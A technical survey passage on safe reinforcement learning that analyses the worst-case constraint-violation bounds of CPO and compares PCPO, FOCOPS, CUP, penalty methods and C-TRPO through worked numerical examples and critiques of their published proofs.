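### States the old policy rarely visits

δ limits only the average KL divergence across states, so the divergence can be as large as δ/w in a state where the old policy spends a fraction w of its discounted time. For example, when δ = 0.01, a state that accounts for 1% of that time can have a divergence of 1 if the policy stays the same in every other state.

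Suppose the agent in the crossing example crosses with probability p = 0.004 and is careless with probability q = 0.1. It spends 0.36% of its discounted time in state 1. If an update makes it careless every time, the KL divergence in that state is ln 10, or about 2.3, but this adds only 0.008 to the average KL divergence. The update can also double p to 0.008 and remain inside a trust region with δ = 0.01.

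The surrogate predicts a cost return of 0.039 for this policy, and the true value is 0.071. Both are small because the agent still seldom crosses. But in the one state where it can do harm, its probability of acting carelessly has risen from 10% to 100% in one update. ε_C is now 0.9, so the worst-case violation is 11.5, which is more than the largest cost return possible at γ = 0.9.

The theorem still holds in cases like this because ε_C covers every state, however rare. But the trust region does not keep ε_C small, and the algorithm may have the least data in the states that determine ε_C.

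### What the theorem assumes

Proposition 2 assumes exact values for the current cost return and the cost advantages. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* acknowledges that its bounds, like CPO's, do not account for the error in estimating these quantities from runs of the policy.

The new policy must also satisfy both constraints exactly, but it doesn't have to be the best policy that does so, because the derivation of Proposition 2 never uses the objective. *Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2024) makes part of this requirement explicit by stating CPO's bound only for new policies that satisfy the surrogate constraint. Its algorithm, EPO, subtracts a penalty from the objective when the surrogate exceeds the limit instead of enforcing the constraint directly, so the condition needs checking after each update.

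The limit on D can also fail to hold. The 2026 paper on robust reinforcement learning derives its violation bound for D ≤ δ but trains with the clipped objective of the PPO algorithm, which removes the incentive to change the probabilities of recorded actions beyond a set ratio. Clipping usually keeps D small but does not enforce a particular limit. EPO also clips, but it stops updating on a batch of data once the measured average divergence exceeds δ.

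Finally, the trust region must contain a policy that satisfies the surrogate constraint. It always does when the current policy is feasible, but it may not after a violation, because one update can reduce the surrogate by at most √(2δ)·M/(1 − γ), where M is the largest absolute cost advantage of any action. The worst-case violation is γε_C/((1 − γ)M) times this maximum reduction. If γ = 0.99 and M stays about the same from one policy to the next, one update cannot correct a worst-case violation when ε_C exceeds about 1% of M. CPO then takes a recovery step, which Proposition 2 does not cover.

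Even when all these conditions hold, nobody can calculate the worst-case violation before the update. It depends on δ, which the algorithm sets beforehand, and on ε_C, which depends on the policy that the update will choose.

### Why the excess does not add up

After each update, the agent runs the new policy and measures its cost return. In the crossing example with b = 0.154, it would measure 0.167. The next constraint would start from that figure and require the next policy's surrogate to be at least 0.013 lower. As long as each constraint can be satisfied, Proposition 2 limits the cost return after every update to b plus one worst-case violation. An algorithm that used the surrogate's prediction instead of measuring would start the next update from 0.154, and its errors could accumulate.

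Cost regret can still grow with every update, since each policy may exceed the limit by the full worst-case amount. Losses in reward can also accumulate, because Proposition 1 compares each policy only with the one before it. Ten updates could lower the return by ten times the worst-case loss for one.

Comparing CPO with an update that ignores cost shows how much the fixed limit matters. If the current policy is feasible, any policy in the trust region satisfies

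J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ b + ε_C/(1 − γ) + √(2δ)·γε_C/(1 − γ)²,

because the average cost advantage cannot exceed ε_C. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives a bound of this form for an algorithm whose final stage fits the neural network without a cost constraint. At γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01 the excess is 1,500 ε_C, compared with 1,400 ε_C for CPO. For the same ε_C, the surrogate constraint therefore improves the one-step guarantee by only about 7%. The benefit appears over many updates. An update that ignores cost starts from wherever the previous policy ended up, so its bound can rise each time, while CPO's returns to b plus one violation.

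### Tightening the limit in advance

A simple precaution is to give the algorithm a lower limit than the real one. If CPO uses b − m instead of b, Proposition 2 becomes

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ b − m + √(2δ)·γε_C/(1 − γ)².

The margin m lowers the guaranteed cost by exactly m. It does not make the surrogate more accurate, because the error for a given new policy depends only on the visitation distributions and cost advantages, which do not depend on the limit.

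With m = 0.014 in the crossing example, CPO must keep the surrogate at or below 0.140. If the agent again raises p and q together, it can raise them only to about 0.136. The true cost return is then 0.149, within the real limit of 0.154. The surrogate's error falls from about 0.014 to 0.009 only because the agent takes a smaller step, and at p = q = 0.145 the error would still be about 0.014.

A margin of 0.014 was enough here because the actual error was small. For the theorem alone to guarantee feasibility, the margin would have to match the worst-case violation, which is 0.57 for the step to 0.145 and larger than the limit itself. At γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε_C = 0.1, the required margin is 140, although no cost return can exceed 100. Practitioners therefore choose margins that cover the errors that usually occur but do not guarantee feasibility.

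Safety margins also reduce reward. The warehouse robot's return is always 10 plus its cost return, so a margin of 0.5 lowers the highest return it can earn from 11.8 to 11.3.

The error term in the certified update also acts as a margin, but it is zero when the policy doesn't change and grows with the size of the step. A fixed margin m applies even when the policy doesn't change. If J_C(π_k) lies between b − m and b, the current policy is feasible but violates the tightened constraint. Proposition 1's guarantee on the return then no longer holds, and the trust region may contain no policy that satisfies the tightened constraint.

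The margin can also vary with the policy. In most of their experiments, Achiam and colleagues added to each step's cost a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. This addition is never negative, so the total overstates the true cost return, and does so by more for policies that often come close to danger. The margin is the expected discounted sum of the additions. The error term must then use the advantages of the enlarged cost, so ε_C may change too. In experiments comparing CPO with and without the added cost, the addition almost completely compensated for CPO's approximation errors, although CPO nearly met the limit without it.

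In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) present MICE, an algorithm that keeps a memory of unsafe states the previous policy visited. To offset cost estimates that are too low, MICE adds cost to states that resemble the stored ones. Gao and colleagues also derive a worst-case violation for the MICE update.

### CUP's Theorem 2

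The baseline comparison mentioned above was for CUP, the algorithm that Yang and colleagues propose. CUP first improves the reward, which may produce an infeasible policy, and then projects, meaning that it looks for the closest policy that satisfies

surrogate + β√D ≤ b.

Here β is a setting that the user chooses, and D has the two policies in the opposite order, which makes little difference for small steps. CUP's surrogate uses generalised advantage estimation (GAE), an advantage estimator with a parameter λ (unrelated to the Lagrangian multiplier). At λ = 0 the surrogate is the same as CPO's, and Theorem 2 of the CUP paper becomes

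J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ b + β·√(2χ)·γε_C/(1 − γ)²,

where χ is the average KL divergence between the current policy and the one before projection. This is CPO's worst-case violation with χ in place of δ, multiplied by β.

The multiplication by β is suspicious because a larger β makes the constraint stricter, which should lower the cost bound, but the theorem's bound rises with β. At β = 0, the theorem gives exact feasibility, J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ b, but the projection constrains only the surrogate, as CPO does, and that does not guarantee feasibility.

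The crossing example contradicts this. Let b = 0.154, let each careless act earn a reward of 1, and restrict the agent to policies with p = q between 0.1 and 0.145. Without a penalty on the change in policy, the improvement step chooses 0.145. The surrogate is just within the limit, so projection leaves the policy unchanged, but the policy's true cost return is 0.167, which is above the limit. The theorem is therefore false at β = 0 and, by continuity, for sufficiently small positive β.

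The mistake is in Appendix G of the paper. The proof correctly writes down the constraint that the new policy satisfies. It then applies the paper's own bound on the change in cost, Proposition 2 of the CUP paper, but multiplies the error term by β. That proposition contains no such factor. Without it, the same two ingredients give, at λ = 0,

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ b + (√2·γε_C/(1 − γ)² − β)·√D.

Setting β = 0 gives CPO's guarantee, and setting β = √2·γε_C/(1 − γ)² removes the excess, as in the certified update. The upper bound on the cost falls as β rises. In a remark after the theorem, Yang and colleagues claim the opposite, that safety becomes exact as β approaches zero.

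The proof also has a weakness in how it replaces the final policy's divergence with χ. It relies on the fact that projecting onto a convex set cannot take a policy further from a point already in that set. This requires the current policy to be feasible, which the proof assumes but the theorem does not state. It also requires the constraint set to be convex, but the set of neural-network weights that satisfy a cost constraint generally isn't. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) and *ACPO* (2023), which use similar arguments, both state that the set must be closed and convex. The proof then swaps the two policies in the KL divergence, which is only approximately valid and only for small steps. Measuring D for the final policy, in the order that the constraint uses, and putting it into the corrected bound avoids both the projection and the swap.

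## Solving the update for a neural-network policy

CPO's bound on the worst-case constraint violation holds for any new policy that satisfies the surrogate constraint and stays inside the trust region. Finding such a policy is difficult because both conditions depend on thousands of network weights. CPO solves a simplified problem and then checks whether the solution meets the original conditions. Three later algorithms, PCPO, FOCOPS and CUP, start from the same kind of surrogate but find the new policy differently.

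### From recorded steps to a quadratic problem

In each update, the agent first runs the current policy, π_k. Achiam and colleagues collected 50,000 or 100,000 steps per update in their experiments. Every quantity below is an average over such a batch, so it has some sampling error.

The recorded costs give an estimate of J_C(π_k), and subtracting the limit b gives c = J_C(π_k) − b, which is negative when the policy is below the limit. Advantages are harder to estimate. CPO trains separate networks to predict reward and cost values, then uses GAE to turn the predictions into advantages, which adds bias. For the two more complex robots, Achiam and colleagues set GAE's λ to 0.95 for reward but 0.5 for cost. Without this extra discounting, the estimated cost gradient was much too large and the algorithm took unsafe steps. Overestimating the gradient is dangerous when the policy is already over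 the limit, because a small correction then appears to be enough.

The recorded states are also not quite a sample from the visitation distribution d^π, which gives a state t steps into a run the weight γ^t. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) weights all recorded states equally in its sample formulas. With its settings of γ = 0.99 and runs of up to 1,000 steps, the first 100 steps of a full-length run have 63% of the weight in d^π but 10% in an equal average.

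Let θ be the network's weights and x = θ − θ_k the change in them. CPO estimates two gradients:

g = E[∇ log π(a|s) · A(s, a)] and g_C = E[∇ log π(a|s) · A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ).

The logarithm appears because, at the current weights, the ratio π_θ(a|s)/π_k(a|s) has the same gradient as log π_θ(a|s). CPO then replaces the change in each surrogate with a linear approximation, g·x for reward and g_C·x for cost.

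A straight line cannot represent the KL divergence, which is zero at x = 0 and has zero gradient there. Its first non-zero term is quadratic, ½ x·Hx, where H is the matrix of second derivatives, also called the Fisher information matrix. CPO drops all the higher terms. The simplified problem is

maximise g·x subject to c + g_C·x ≤ 0 and ½ x·Hx ≤ δ.

The crossing example from earlier shows how much these approximations can matter. Suppose its two weights are the log-odds of p and q, and an update raises both by the same amount from p = q = 0.1. With δ = 0.01, the quadratic trust region allows a rise of 0.471 in each weight. The linear estimate of the new cost return is 0.150, under the limit of 0.154. But the probabilities are nonlinear in the log-odds, and p and q rise to 0.151. The surrogate is then 0.164 and the KL divergence 0.0128, so the step exceeds both the cost limit and δ, although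 the approximations indicated that it would meet both.

### Two prices instead of thousands of weights

The simplified problem still has one unknown for every weight. Duality reduces it to two unknowns, a price η on KL divergence and a price ν on cost. For given prices, the best step is

x = (1/η) H⁻¹(g − νg_C).

The bracket is the reward gradient minus ν times the cost gradient. Multiplying by H⁻¹ makes the step longer in directions that hardly change the policy, and η sets the overall length. It remains to find the prices, by minimising

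(q − 2νr + ν²s)/(2η) + ηδ − νc,

where q = g·H⁻¹g, r = g·H⁻¹g_C and s = g_C·H⁻¹g_C. With m cost limits there are m + 1 prices. With one limit there is a formula. If the best reward step already satisfies the linear cost constraint, then ν = 0 and η = √(q/(2δ)). Otherwise, as long as some step meets both constraints,

η = √((q − r²/s)/(2δ − c²/s)) and ν = (r + ηc)/s.

The boundary of the cost constraint lies entirely outside the trust region exactly when c²/s exceeds 2δ. In that case, either every step in the trust region meets the constraint or none does. If none does, CPO takes a recovery step.

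Solving for the Lagrange multipliers adds no new approximation, but the published formulas scale δ differently. Achiam and colleagues print the dual with δ/2 where the problem above requires δ, and the trust region in their appendix lacks the factor ½. Entering δ in those formulas therefore gives a step with half the intended KL divergence. Replacing δ with 2δ corrects this.

The dual variable ν has the same role as the multiplier in a Lagrangian method, but CPO computes it from scratch for every update instead of adjusting the previous value.

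### One step in two parameters

Suppose a policy has two parameters, H is the identity matrix, δ = 0.02 and g = (1, 1). The first parameter may rise by at most 0.05, so g_C = (1, 0) and c = −0.05. The trust region is a circle of radius 0.2.

Without the cost limit, the best step is (0.141, 0.141), which raises the first parameter too far. For the constrained problem, q = 2 and r = s = 1, so the formulas give η = 5.16 and ν = 0.742. CPO therefore moves to

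(1/5.16) × (1 − 0.742, 1) = (0.05, 0.194).

This step is exactly at the cost limit and on the edge of the circle. Its linear reward gain is 0.244, compared with 0.283 without the cost limit. The Lagrange multipliers measure how much the gain would grow if each constraint were relaxed slightly. Relaxing the cost limit would increase the gain by 0.742 times the change, and increasing δ would increase it by 5.16 times the change.

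### Avoiding the matrix inverse

In the example, H⁻¹ was trivial to compute. The CPO experiments used networks with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, or about 4,500 weights for the four-legged robot. H then has about 20 million entries, and inverting it at every update would take too much computation.

CPO needs only two products, H⁻¹g and H⁻¹g_C. The conjugate gradient method computes each one iteratively, multiplying H by one vector per iteration without storing H. In exact arithmetic, it would reach the exact answer in at most as many iterations as there are weights. Implementations stop much sooner, which introduces another approximation. Zhang and colleagues limited CPO to ten iterations. They also used a damping coefficient of 0.01, which adds a small multiple of the identity to H and slightly changes the trust region.

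Ten conjugate-gradient iterations can be too few. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, the 2020 paper that introduced PCPO, reports a traffic-light task in which one version of PCPO violated the constraint more than TRPO, an algorithm that ignores cost. The paper attributes this to an H whose largest eigenvalue was many times its smallest. Conjugate gradients converge slowly on such a matrix, so the estimate of H⁻¹g_C was inaccurate. Increasing the number of iterations to twenty reduced the error and the violation.

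### Testing the step and shortening it

The proposed step may still violate the constraints, so CPO ends with a backtracking line search. The search evaluates the proposed network on the recorded data, computing the actual surrogate cost and average KL divergence instead of their linear and quadratic approximations. If either is too high, CPO shortens the step and tests again. Zhang and colleagues' version of CPO multiplied the step by 0.8 each time, up to ten times.

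In the crossing example, both tests pass after a single reduction. The log-odds now rise by 0.377, p and q become 0.139, the surrogate is 0.145 and the KL divergence is 0.0078. The new policy's true cost return is 0.155, still slightly above the limit of 0.154, because the line search tests the surrogate and not the cost return.

Zhang and colleagues list three sources of error in CPO: sampling, the linear and quadratic Taylor approximations above, and conjugate gradients. They argue that these errors often produce infeasible updates. This argument is weaker for the Taylor approximations and conjugate gradients because of the line search. Proposition 2 holds however the algorithm found the policy, so a poor proposal that fails the test reduces the reward gained but not safety. The test can miss sampling errors, because it uses the same batch as the proposal and the same errors can affect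 both.

Backtracking is also less useful once the policy is over the limit. If the full step only just brings the linearised cost down to the limit, every shorter step leaves it above. The algorithm may then reject the whole update and waste the batch.

*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* compares CPO with and without the line search at δ = 0.01. Without the line search, the reward varied much more between runs, especially on a task in which a point mass circles inside a safe area. Policies trained without it also reached the cost limit slightly sooner, which fits the paper's explanation that the line search usually shortens steps.

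### PCPO: improve first, then project

PCPO splits the update in two. It first takes the best reward step in the trust region, as TRPO does, without considering cost:

x₁ = √(2δ/q) · H⁻¹g.

It then moves to the nearest point that satisfies the linear cost constraint:

x₂ = x₁ − max(0, (g_C·x₁ + c)/(g_C·L⁻¹g_C)) · L⁻¹g_C.

The matrix L defines "nearest". With L = H, PCPO measures distance by the quadratic approximation to KL divergence, and with L set to the identity, it uses Euclidean distance between weights. If there are several cost limits, PCPO projects onto each constraint in turn.

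In the two-parameter example, H is the identity, so the two projections give the same result. PCPO first moves to (0.141, 0.141) and then projects to (0.05, 0.141), for a linear reward gain of 0.191, compared with CPO's 0.244. The projection cuts the first parameter's increase from 0.141 to 0.05, but PCPO doesn't then raise the second parameter further, so its final step uses only 0.011 of the 0.02 that the trust region allows. CPO maximizes the linear reward gain over all steps that meet both constraints, so PCPO can never gain more on the same simplified problem while it stays in the trust region.

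The choice of projection matters when the parameters interact. Suppose H has ones on the diagonal and −0.9 elsewhere, so that raising both parameters together barely changes the policy. The reward step is then (0.447, 0.447). The KL projection moves to (0.05, 0.090), where the quadratic KL divergence is only 0.001. The Euclidean projection moves to (0.05, 0.447), where the divergence is 0.081, four times the limit. CPO would move to (0.05, 0.244).

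When the current policy is feasible, the KL projection cannot leave the quadratic trust region, because the linear cost constraint defines a convex set. The Euclidean projection can leave it, but avoids estimating H⁻¹g_C, which caused trouble in the traffic-light task. The two versions can also stop at different points. On the edge of the cost constraint, the KL version stops when g points in the same direction as g_C, the usual condition for a constrained optimum. The Euclidean version stops when H⁻¹g points in the same direction as g_C, even though a feasible step may still increase reward.

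PCPO's violation bounds cover only the KL projection. If the current policy is feasible, the bound is the same as CPO's. If the current policy exceeds the limit by c > 0, the bound becomes

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ b + √(2(δ + c²/(2s)))·γε_C/(1 − γ)².

The added term c²/(2s) is the quadratic KL divergence of the shortest step that removes the excess. In the two-parameter example, an excess of 0.1 raises δ from 0.02 to an effective 0.025, so the worst-case violation grows by 12% for the same ε_C. With an excess of 0.3, no step in the trust region meets the cost constraint, and CPO would need a recovery step. PCPO still produces an update, (−0.3, 0.141), but it lies well outside the trust region.

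The paper also gives a bound on lost reward for the infeasible case, but this bound is wrong in general. Its proof assumes that the new policy's average reward advantage is at least zero, but a policy may have to give up reward to get back under the limit, as in the last example, where the linear change in reward is −0.159. As γ approaches zero, the loss the theorem allows shrinks to zero, while the reward the agent must give up does not.

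PCPO has no line search, so errors from the linear and quadratic approximations directly affect the new policy. The PCPO experiments kept these errors small by setting δ to 10⁻⁴, a hundredth of the value in the CPO experiments. The constraint in the paper's projection step also mistakenly omits the factor 1/(1 − γ) on the average cost advantage, although the proof includes it. At γ = 0.99, using the printed constraint would understate the predicted change in cost by a factor of 100.

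### FOCOPS: solve for the policy, then fit the network

The difficulty so far has come from optimizing over the network's weights. FOCOPS, an algorithm by Zhang and colleagues, leaves the weights out of the first half of the problem, where it finds the best policy whether or not a network can represent it. The unknowns are the action probabilities in each state. The surrogate reward and cost are linear in these probabilities and the KL divergence is convex, so no Taylor approximation is necessary.

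With a price η on KL divergence and a price ν on cost, the problem separates into one small problem per state:

maximise Σ_a π(a|s) [A(s, a) − νA_C(s, a) − η ln(π(a|s)/π_k(a|s))],

where the probabilities must sum to one. Setting the derivative with respect to π(a|s) to zero gives

A(s, a) − νA_C(s, a) − η ln(π(a|s)/π_k(a|s)) = constant,

and solving for π(a|s) gives the optimal policy π*:

π*(a|s) = π_k(a|s) · exp((A(s, a) − νA_C(s, a))/η) / Z(s).

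Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to one. The new policy π* reweights the old one, putting more probability on actions whose reward advantage exceeds ν times their cost advantage. Zhang's group compares η to a temperature. The new policy stays close to the old one when η is large, and almost always chooses the action with the best score when η is small.

For the warehouse robot from the first section, the reward and cost advantages at p = 0.2 are equal, both 0.72 for "aisle" and −0.18 for "floor". With η = 1.5, the formula raises p to 0.313 if ν = 0 and to 0.252 if ν = 0.5. At ν = 1, the correct value for this robot, p stays at 0.2, and at ν = 2 it falls to 0.121. A plain Lagrangian best response would instead jump between always and never entering the aisle.

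A neural network usually cannot reproduce π* exactly, so FOCOPS fits one by minimising the average KL divergence from the network's policy to π*. The gradient in each state is

∇KL(π_θ, π_k) − (1/η) E[(∇π_θ(a|s)/π_k(a|s)) · (A(s, a) − νA_C(s, a))],

with actions drawn from π_k. Z(s) does not depend on the weights, so it disappears from the gradient and FOCOPS never has to compute it here. Ordinary gradient descent does the rest, without H or conjugate gradients. To keep the network close to the old policy, FOCOPS ignores recorded states where the KL divergence already exceeds δ, and stops using the batch when the average does.

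The prices are the weak point. Computing them exactly requires Z(s), which can be a sum or integral over a very large set of actions. Zhang and colleagues therefore fix η by tuning and adjust only ν. The exact derivative of the dual with respect to ν is

(1 − γ)(b − J_C(π_k)) − E[A_C(s, a)],

with actions drawn from π*. They set the last term to zero on the grounds that π* is close to π_k. This leaves the Lagrangian update from the first section, with a cap on ν. But the term they drop is the surrogate's prediction of how the update will change the cost.

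For example, suppose the warehouse robot starts with p = 0.2, exactly at the limit, and ν = 0. CPO would keep p at 0.2, since the surrogate for this robot is exact. FOCOPS would set a target of 0.313. Stopping at a KL divergence of 0.02, the value Zhang's group used on most tasks, would hold p to about 0.28, giving a cost return of about 2.55 against a limit of 1.8. With their step size of 0.01, this excess would raise ν by less than 0.01, far short of the correct value of 1.

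The paper's "approximate" guarantee is CPO's bound applied to π*. It requires a feasible current policy and exact values of the Lagrange multipliers η and ν, so it doesn't cover a fixed η or the simplified rule for ν. It also doesn't cover the fitted network, which is the policy the agent runs. The general surrogate bound does cover that network.

### CUP: square-root penalties and a first-order projection

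CUP combines PCPO's two stages with first-order training. Its improvement step has no trust region. It subtracts a penalty for changing the policy:

maximise E[Ā(s)] − α√D.

The square root comes from the surrogate bound, as in the certified update, and α is now the penalty's coefficient. The square root makes a fixed α hard to choose, because near the current policy both √D and the reward gain grow in proportion to the length of the step. In the two-parameter example, a step of length ℓ along (1, 1) gains 1.41ℓ and incurs a penalty of 0.71αℓ. The best step therefore has length zero if α is above 2, while for α below 2 a longer step is always better until the curvature that this approximation ignores becomes significant.

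For practical use, Yang and colleagues also describe a version that replaces the penalty with PPO's clipped objective, which usually keeps D small.

The projection step looks for the policy closest in KL divergence to the improved one, subject to

surrogate + β√D ≤ b.

With β = 0 and the same quadratic approximations, this is PCPO's KL projection. In the two-parameter example, it would again move (0.141, 0.141) to (0.05, 0.141). With β = 0.2, it would move the same point to about (0.032, 0.127), because the penalty reserves part of the cost allowance for the surrogate's error.

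CUP solves the projection with a price ν on the constraint. It forms the function

KL(improved policy, new policy) + ν · (surrogate + β√D − b),

then moves the weights down its gradient and ν up its gradient, keeping ν at or above zero. Yang and colleagues present the absence of convex approximations as CUP's main advantage over CPO and PCPO, since nobody has bounded the error that those approximations introduce. Gradient steps do avoid H and its inverse. However, the theorem that justifies exchanging the constraint for a price relies on convexity, which again generally fails for network weights.

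The update for ν also doesn't depend on the new policy. CUP evaluates the gradient at π_k, where D and the predicted change in cost are both zero, so the update again reduces to the Lagrangian one. In the two-parameter example, the current policy's cost is 0.05 below the limit, so ν stays at zero if it starts there. The projection then has no effect, and the weights move toward (0.141, 0.141), which violates the cost constraint. In the experiments, ν likewise stayed inactive while the estimated cost was below the limit. The implementation that the paper describes for comparison with other algorithms also omits β√D from the projection, which removes the margin for the surrogate's error.

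### The four methods compared

The table describes the algorithms as implemented. All four also depend on sampled data and estimated advantages.

| Method | Subproblem | Curvature computation | Further approximations | Main tuning parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | Most linear reward within a linear cost limit and a quadratic trust region | H⁻¹g and H⁻¹g_C by conjugate gradients | Taylor terms and unfinished conjugate gradients, with a line search to test the result | δ, damping, conjugate-gradient iterations, backtracking factor |
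| PCPO | Best reward step in the trust region, then projection onto a linear cost limit | H⁻¹g, plus H⁻¹g_C for the KL projection | Same as CPO but without a line search | δ, type of projection, conjugate-gradient iterations |
| FOCOPS | Best unparameterised policy, then a network fitted to it | None | Fixed η, ν based on the old policy's cost, imperfect fit | η, δ, cap and step size for ν, learning rate |
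| CUP | Clipped or penalised reward step, then a KL projection with a price on cost | None | ν based on the old policy's cost, β√D left out | Clipping ratio or α, step size for ν, learning rate |

CPO and PCPO compute the response to the cost limit from δ and the data. FOCOPS and CUP instead need a step size for ν, and a poor choice can make ν respond too slowly or overshoot. Other FOCOPS settings seem to matter less. Zhang and colleagues tested them on six tasks in which simulated robots had to obey a speed limit. Performance was on average 7.4% worse at other values of η than at the best value, 1.5, and removing the cap on ν reduced performance by 0.3%.

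## Staying inside the limit and recovering from a violation

CPO's cost constraint has no effect on an update until the trust region reaches the limit. In the earlier two-parameter example, both parameters raise reward but only the first raises cost. If the policy starts 0.5 below the limit instead of 0.05, each of the first three updates raises the predicted cost by 0.141, as it would without a limit. The fourth can raise it by only 0.076, which brings it exactly to the limit.

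An update that aims exactly at the limit leaves no margin for error. If the estimated cost is equally likely to be too high or too low, about half of these updates exceed the limit, and surrogate error can add to the excess. The next update, or a recovery step if the excess is too large, lowers the cost, and later updates raise it again as they increase reward.

Milosevic and colleagues attribute CPO's overshoot and oscillation to noisy cost advantages and a constraint that acts only near the boundary. Noise matters more for the oscillation. With exact estimates, CPO overshoots once in the crossing example, to 0.167 against a limit of 0.154, and the next update brings it to within about 0.0002 of the limit.

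An algorithm can approach the cost limit more slowly by changing the objective to penalise costs near the limit, or by changing the trust region to shorten steps towards the limit.

### Penalties and barriers

Let G be the predicted gain in return, E[Ā(s)]/(1 − γ), and a the predicted increase in cost return, E[Ā_C(s)]/(1 − γ). The safety margin is m = b − J_C(π_k), so the predicted excess over the limit is z = a − m. Penalty methods maximise G minus a function of z, and usually rely on PPO's clipping to keep the policy change small.

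IPO (Interior-point Policy Optimization, 2020) adds a logarithmic barrier, κ ln(m − a), to the objective. This term falls to minus infinity as the predicted cost approaches the limit. According to Gao and colleagues, the penalty is excessive near the limit, and the method cannot start from an infeasible policy because the logarithm of a negative margin is undefined.

A fixed barrier also biases the final policy. The warehouse robot's return is always 10 plus its cost return, so IPO in effect maximises J_C + κ ln(1.8 − J_C), which peaks at J_C = 1.8 − κ. With κ = 0.1, the robot settles at a cost return of 1.7 and gives up 0.1 of reward, however long it trains.

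P3O (Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization, 2022) subtracts κ max(0, z), so the penalty is zero inside the limit and grows linearly outside it. This penalty is exact, meaning that a large enough finite κ gives the same solution as the constrained problem. For the robot, κ must be above 1, the correct Lagrange multiplier. At κ = 2 the robot settles at 1.8. The weakness is that the penalty's slope jumps from 0 to κ at z = 0, so P3O, like CPO, reacts only once the limit is within reach. Gao and colleagues add that a constant slope is too weak to correct a severe violation quickly.

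Their own method, EPO, mixes a linear and a quadratic penalty:

κ [α max(0, z) + (1 − α) max(0, z)²].

EPO first rescales z, then sets α to 1 for values up to ½, to 0.5 between ½ and 1, and to 0 above 1. The slope of the penalty, before multiplying by κ, is therefore 1 for small violations and at least 2 for large ones. The penalty needs the linear part near the limit because a quadratic penalty is almost flat there. With a purely quadratic penalty and κ = 2, the robot would settle at 2.05, a permanent violation of 0.25. In practice, EPO replaces max(0, z) with the smooth function ln(1 + e^z), so the penalty starts slightly below the limit.

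Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, propose IP3O, an algorithm that deliberately starts acting before the policy reaches the limit. Its penalty is κz above the limit and κτ(e^{z/τ} − 1) below it. The penalty is negative below the limit, so it rewards the policy for keeping a margin. This reward levels off at κτ, which removes the incentive to keep widening the margin. Hazra and colleagues say that earlier penalty methods, including IPO, act only after a violation. That is true of P3O's penalty, but IPO's logarithmic barrier acts only before a violation.

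IP3O's early incentive introduces a bias too. For the robot, the marginal penalty inside the limit is κe^{z/τ}, which equals the marginal reward of 1 at z = −τ ln κ. With κ = 2 and τ = 1, the robot stops at a cost return of 1.11 and earns 11.11 instead of 11.8. This contradicts the paper's Theorem 1, under which any κ at or above the constraint's Lagrange multiplier solves the constrained problem. The robot's multiplier is 1, and every κ above 1 gives it less than the optimal reward.

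| Method | Where the penalty acts | Robot's final cost return (limit 1.8) |
|---|---|---|
| IPO, κ = 0.1 | Inside the limit, undefined outside | 1.70 |
| P3O, κ = 2 | Outside only | 1.80 |
| EPO before smoothing, κ = 2 | Outside only | 1.80 |
| IP3O, κ = 2 and τ = 1 | Inside and outside | 1.11 |

The two methods in the table that slow the policy before it reaches the limit are also the two that stop short of the best feasible policy. A penalty can avoid this only if it weakens or moves as the policy approaches the optimum.

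### C-TRPO changes the trust region

Constrained Trust Region Policy Optimization (C-TRPO), the method that Milosevic and colleagues propose, leaves the objective alone. It maximises the surrogate return as TRPO does, but measures the size of a step with a divergence that also depends on cost:

D + βB ≤ δ, where B = φ(m − a) − φ(m) + φ′(m)a.

D is the average KL divergence, β sets the strength of the barrier, and φ is a convex function that becomes infinitely steep as its argument approaches zero. The barrier term B is the gap between φ and its tangent line at the current margin, so it is zero when the predicted cost doesn't change and positive otherwise. Milosevic and colleagues use φ(x) = x log x in their experiments, which gives

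B = (m − a) ln((m − a)/m) + a.

For a small change a in cost, B is about a²/(2m), where m is the margin. The same increase in cost therefore uses ten times as much of the trust region when the margin is ten times smaller. A decrease in cost also uses some of the trust region, so the barrier slows moves away from the limit too.

In the two-parameter example with m = 0.5 and β = 1, C-TRPO's quadratic approximation gives the step (0.058, 0.173), compared with (0.141, 0.141) for TRPO. C-TRPO's step uses 12% of the margin. As the margin shrinks, this share rises towards 20% but stays below it, so in the linearised problem the policy approaches the limit without reaching it. C-TRPO uses the rest of the trust region to move the second parameter, which increases reward without adding to the constraint cost.

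B is only a substitute for the term that would guarantee safety. The ideal divergence puts the old policy first and uses the true increase in cost, a*:

B* = m ln(m/(m − a*)) − a*.

This becomes infinite as the new policy's true cost return approaches the limit, so every policy in the ideal trust region is feasible for any finite δ. But a* depends on the cost return of a policy that has not run yet, so C-TRPO replaces a* with the surrogate prediction a and reverses the order of the policies. With x log x, the reversal makes the barrier finite at the limit, as the table shows for a margin of 1.

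| Increase in cost | Approximation a²/(2m) | Surrogate term B | Ideal term B* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.153 | 0.193 |
| 0.9 | 0.405 | 0.670 | 1.403 |
| 0.99 | 0.490 | 0.944 | 3.615 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | infinite |

In general, B equals m at the limit. Once βm is well below δ, the barrier no longer prevents the policy from aiming exactly at the limit. C-TRPO sets the divergence to infinity for predictions beyond the limit, which then has the same effect as CPO's constraint. A proof in the paper treats the surrogate as infinite at the limit too. This is true for φ(x) = −log x, the other function that Milosevic and colleagues suggest, but not for x log x.

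C-TRPO's slower approach to the limit still helps. In the crossing example with p = q, δ = 0.01, β = 1 and a reward of 1 for each careless act, solving its update with exact quantities gives true cost returns of 0.116, 0.140 and 0.153 after the first three updates. The fourth update targets the limit and exceeds it by about a millionth, whereas CPO's first update exceeded it by 0.013. C-TRPO's steps are tiny by the time it reaches the limit, so the surrogate's error is tiny too.

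The right β depends on the units of cost. With x log x, multiplying every cost and the limit by ten also multiplies B by ten, so the same β gives a much stronger barrier.

### C-TRPO's guarantees

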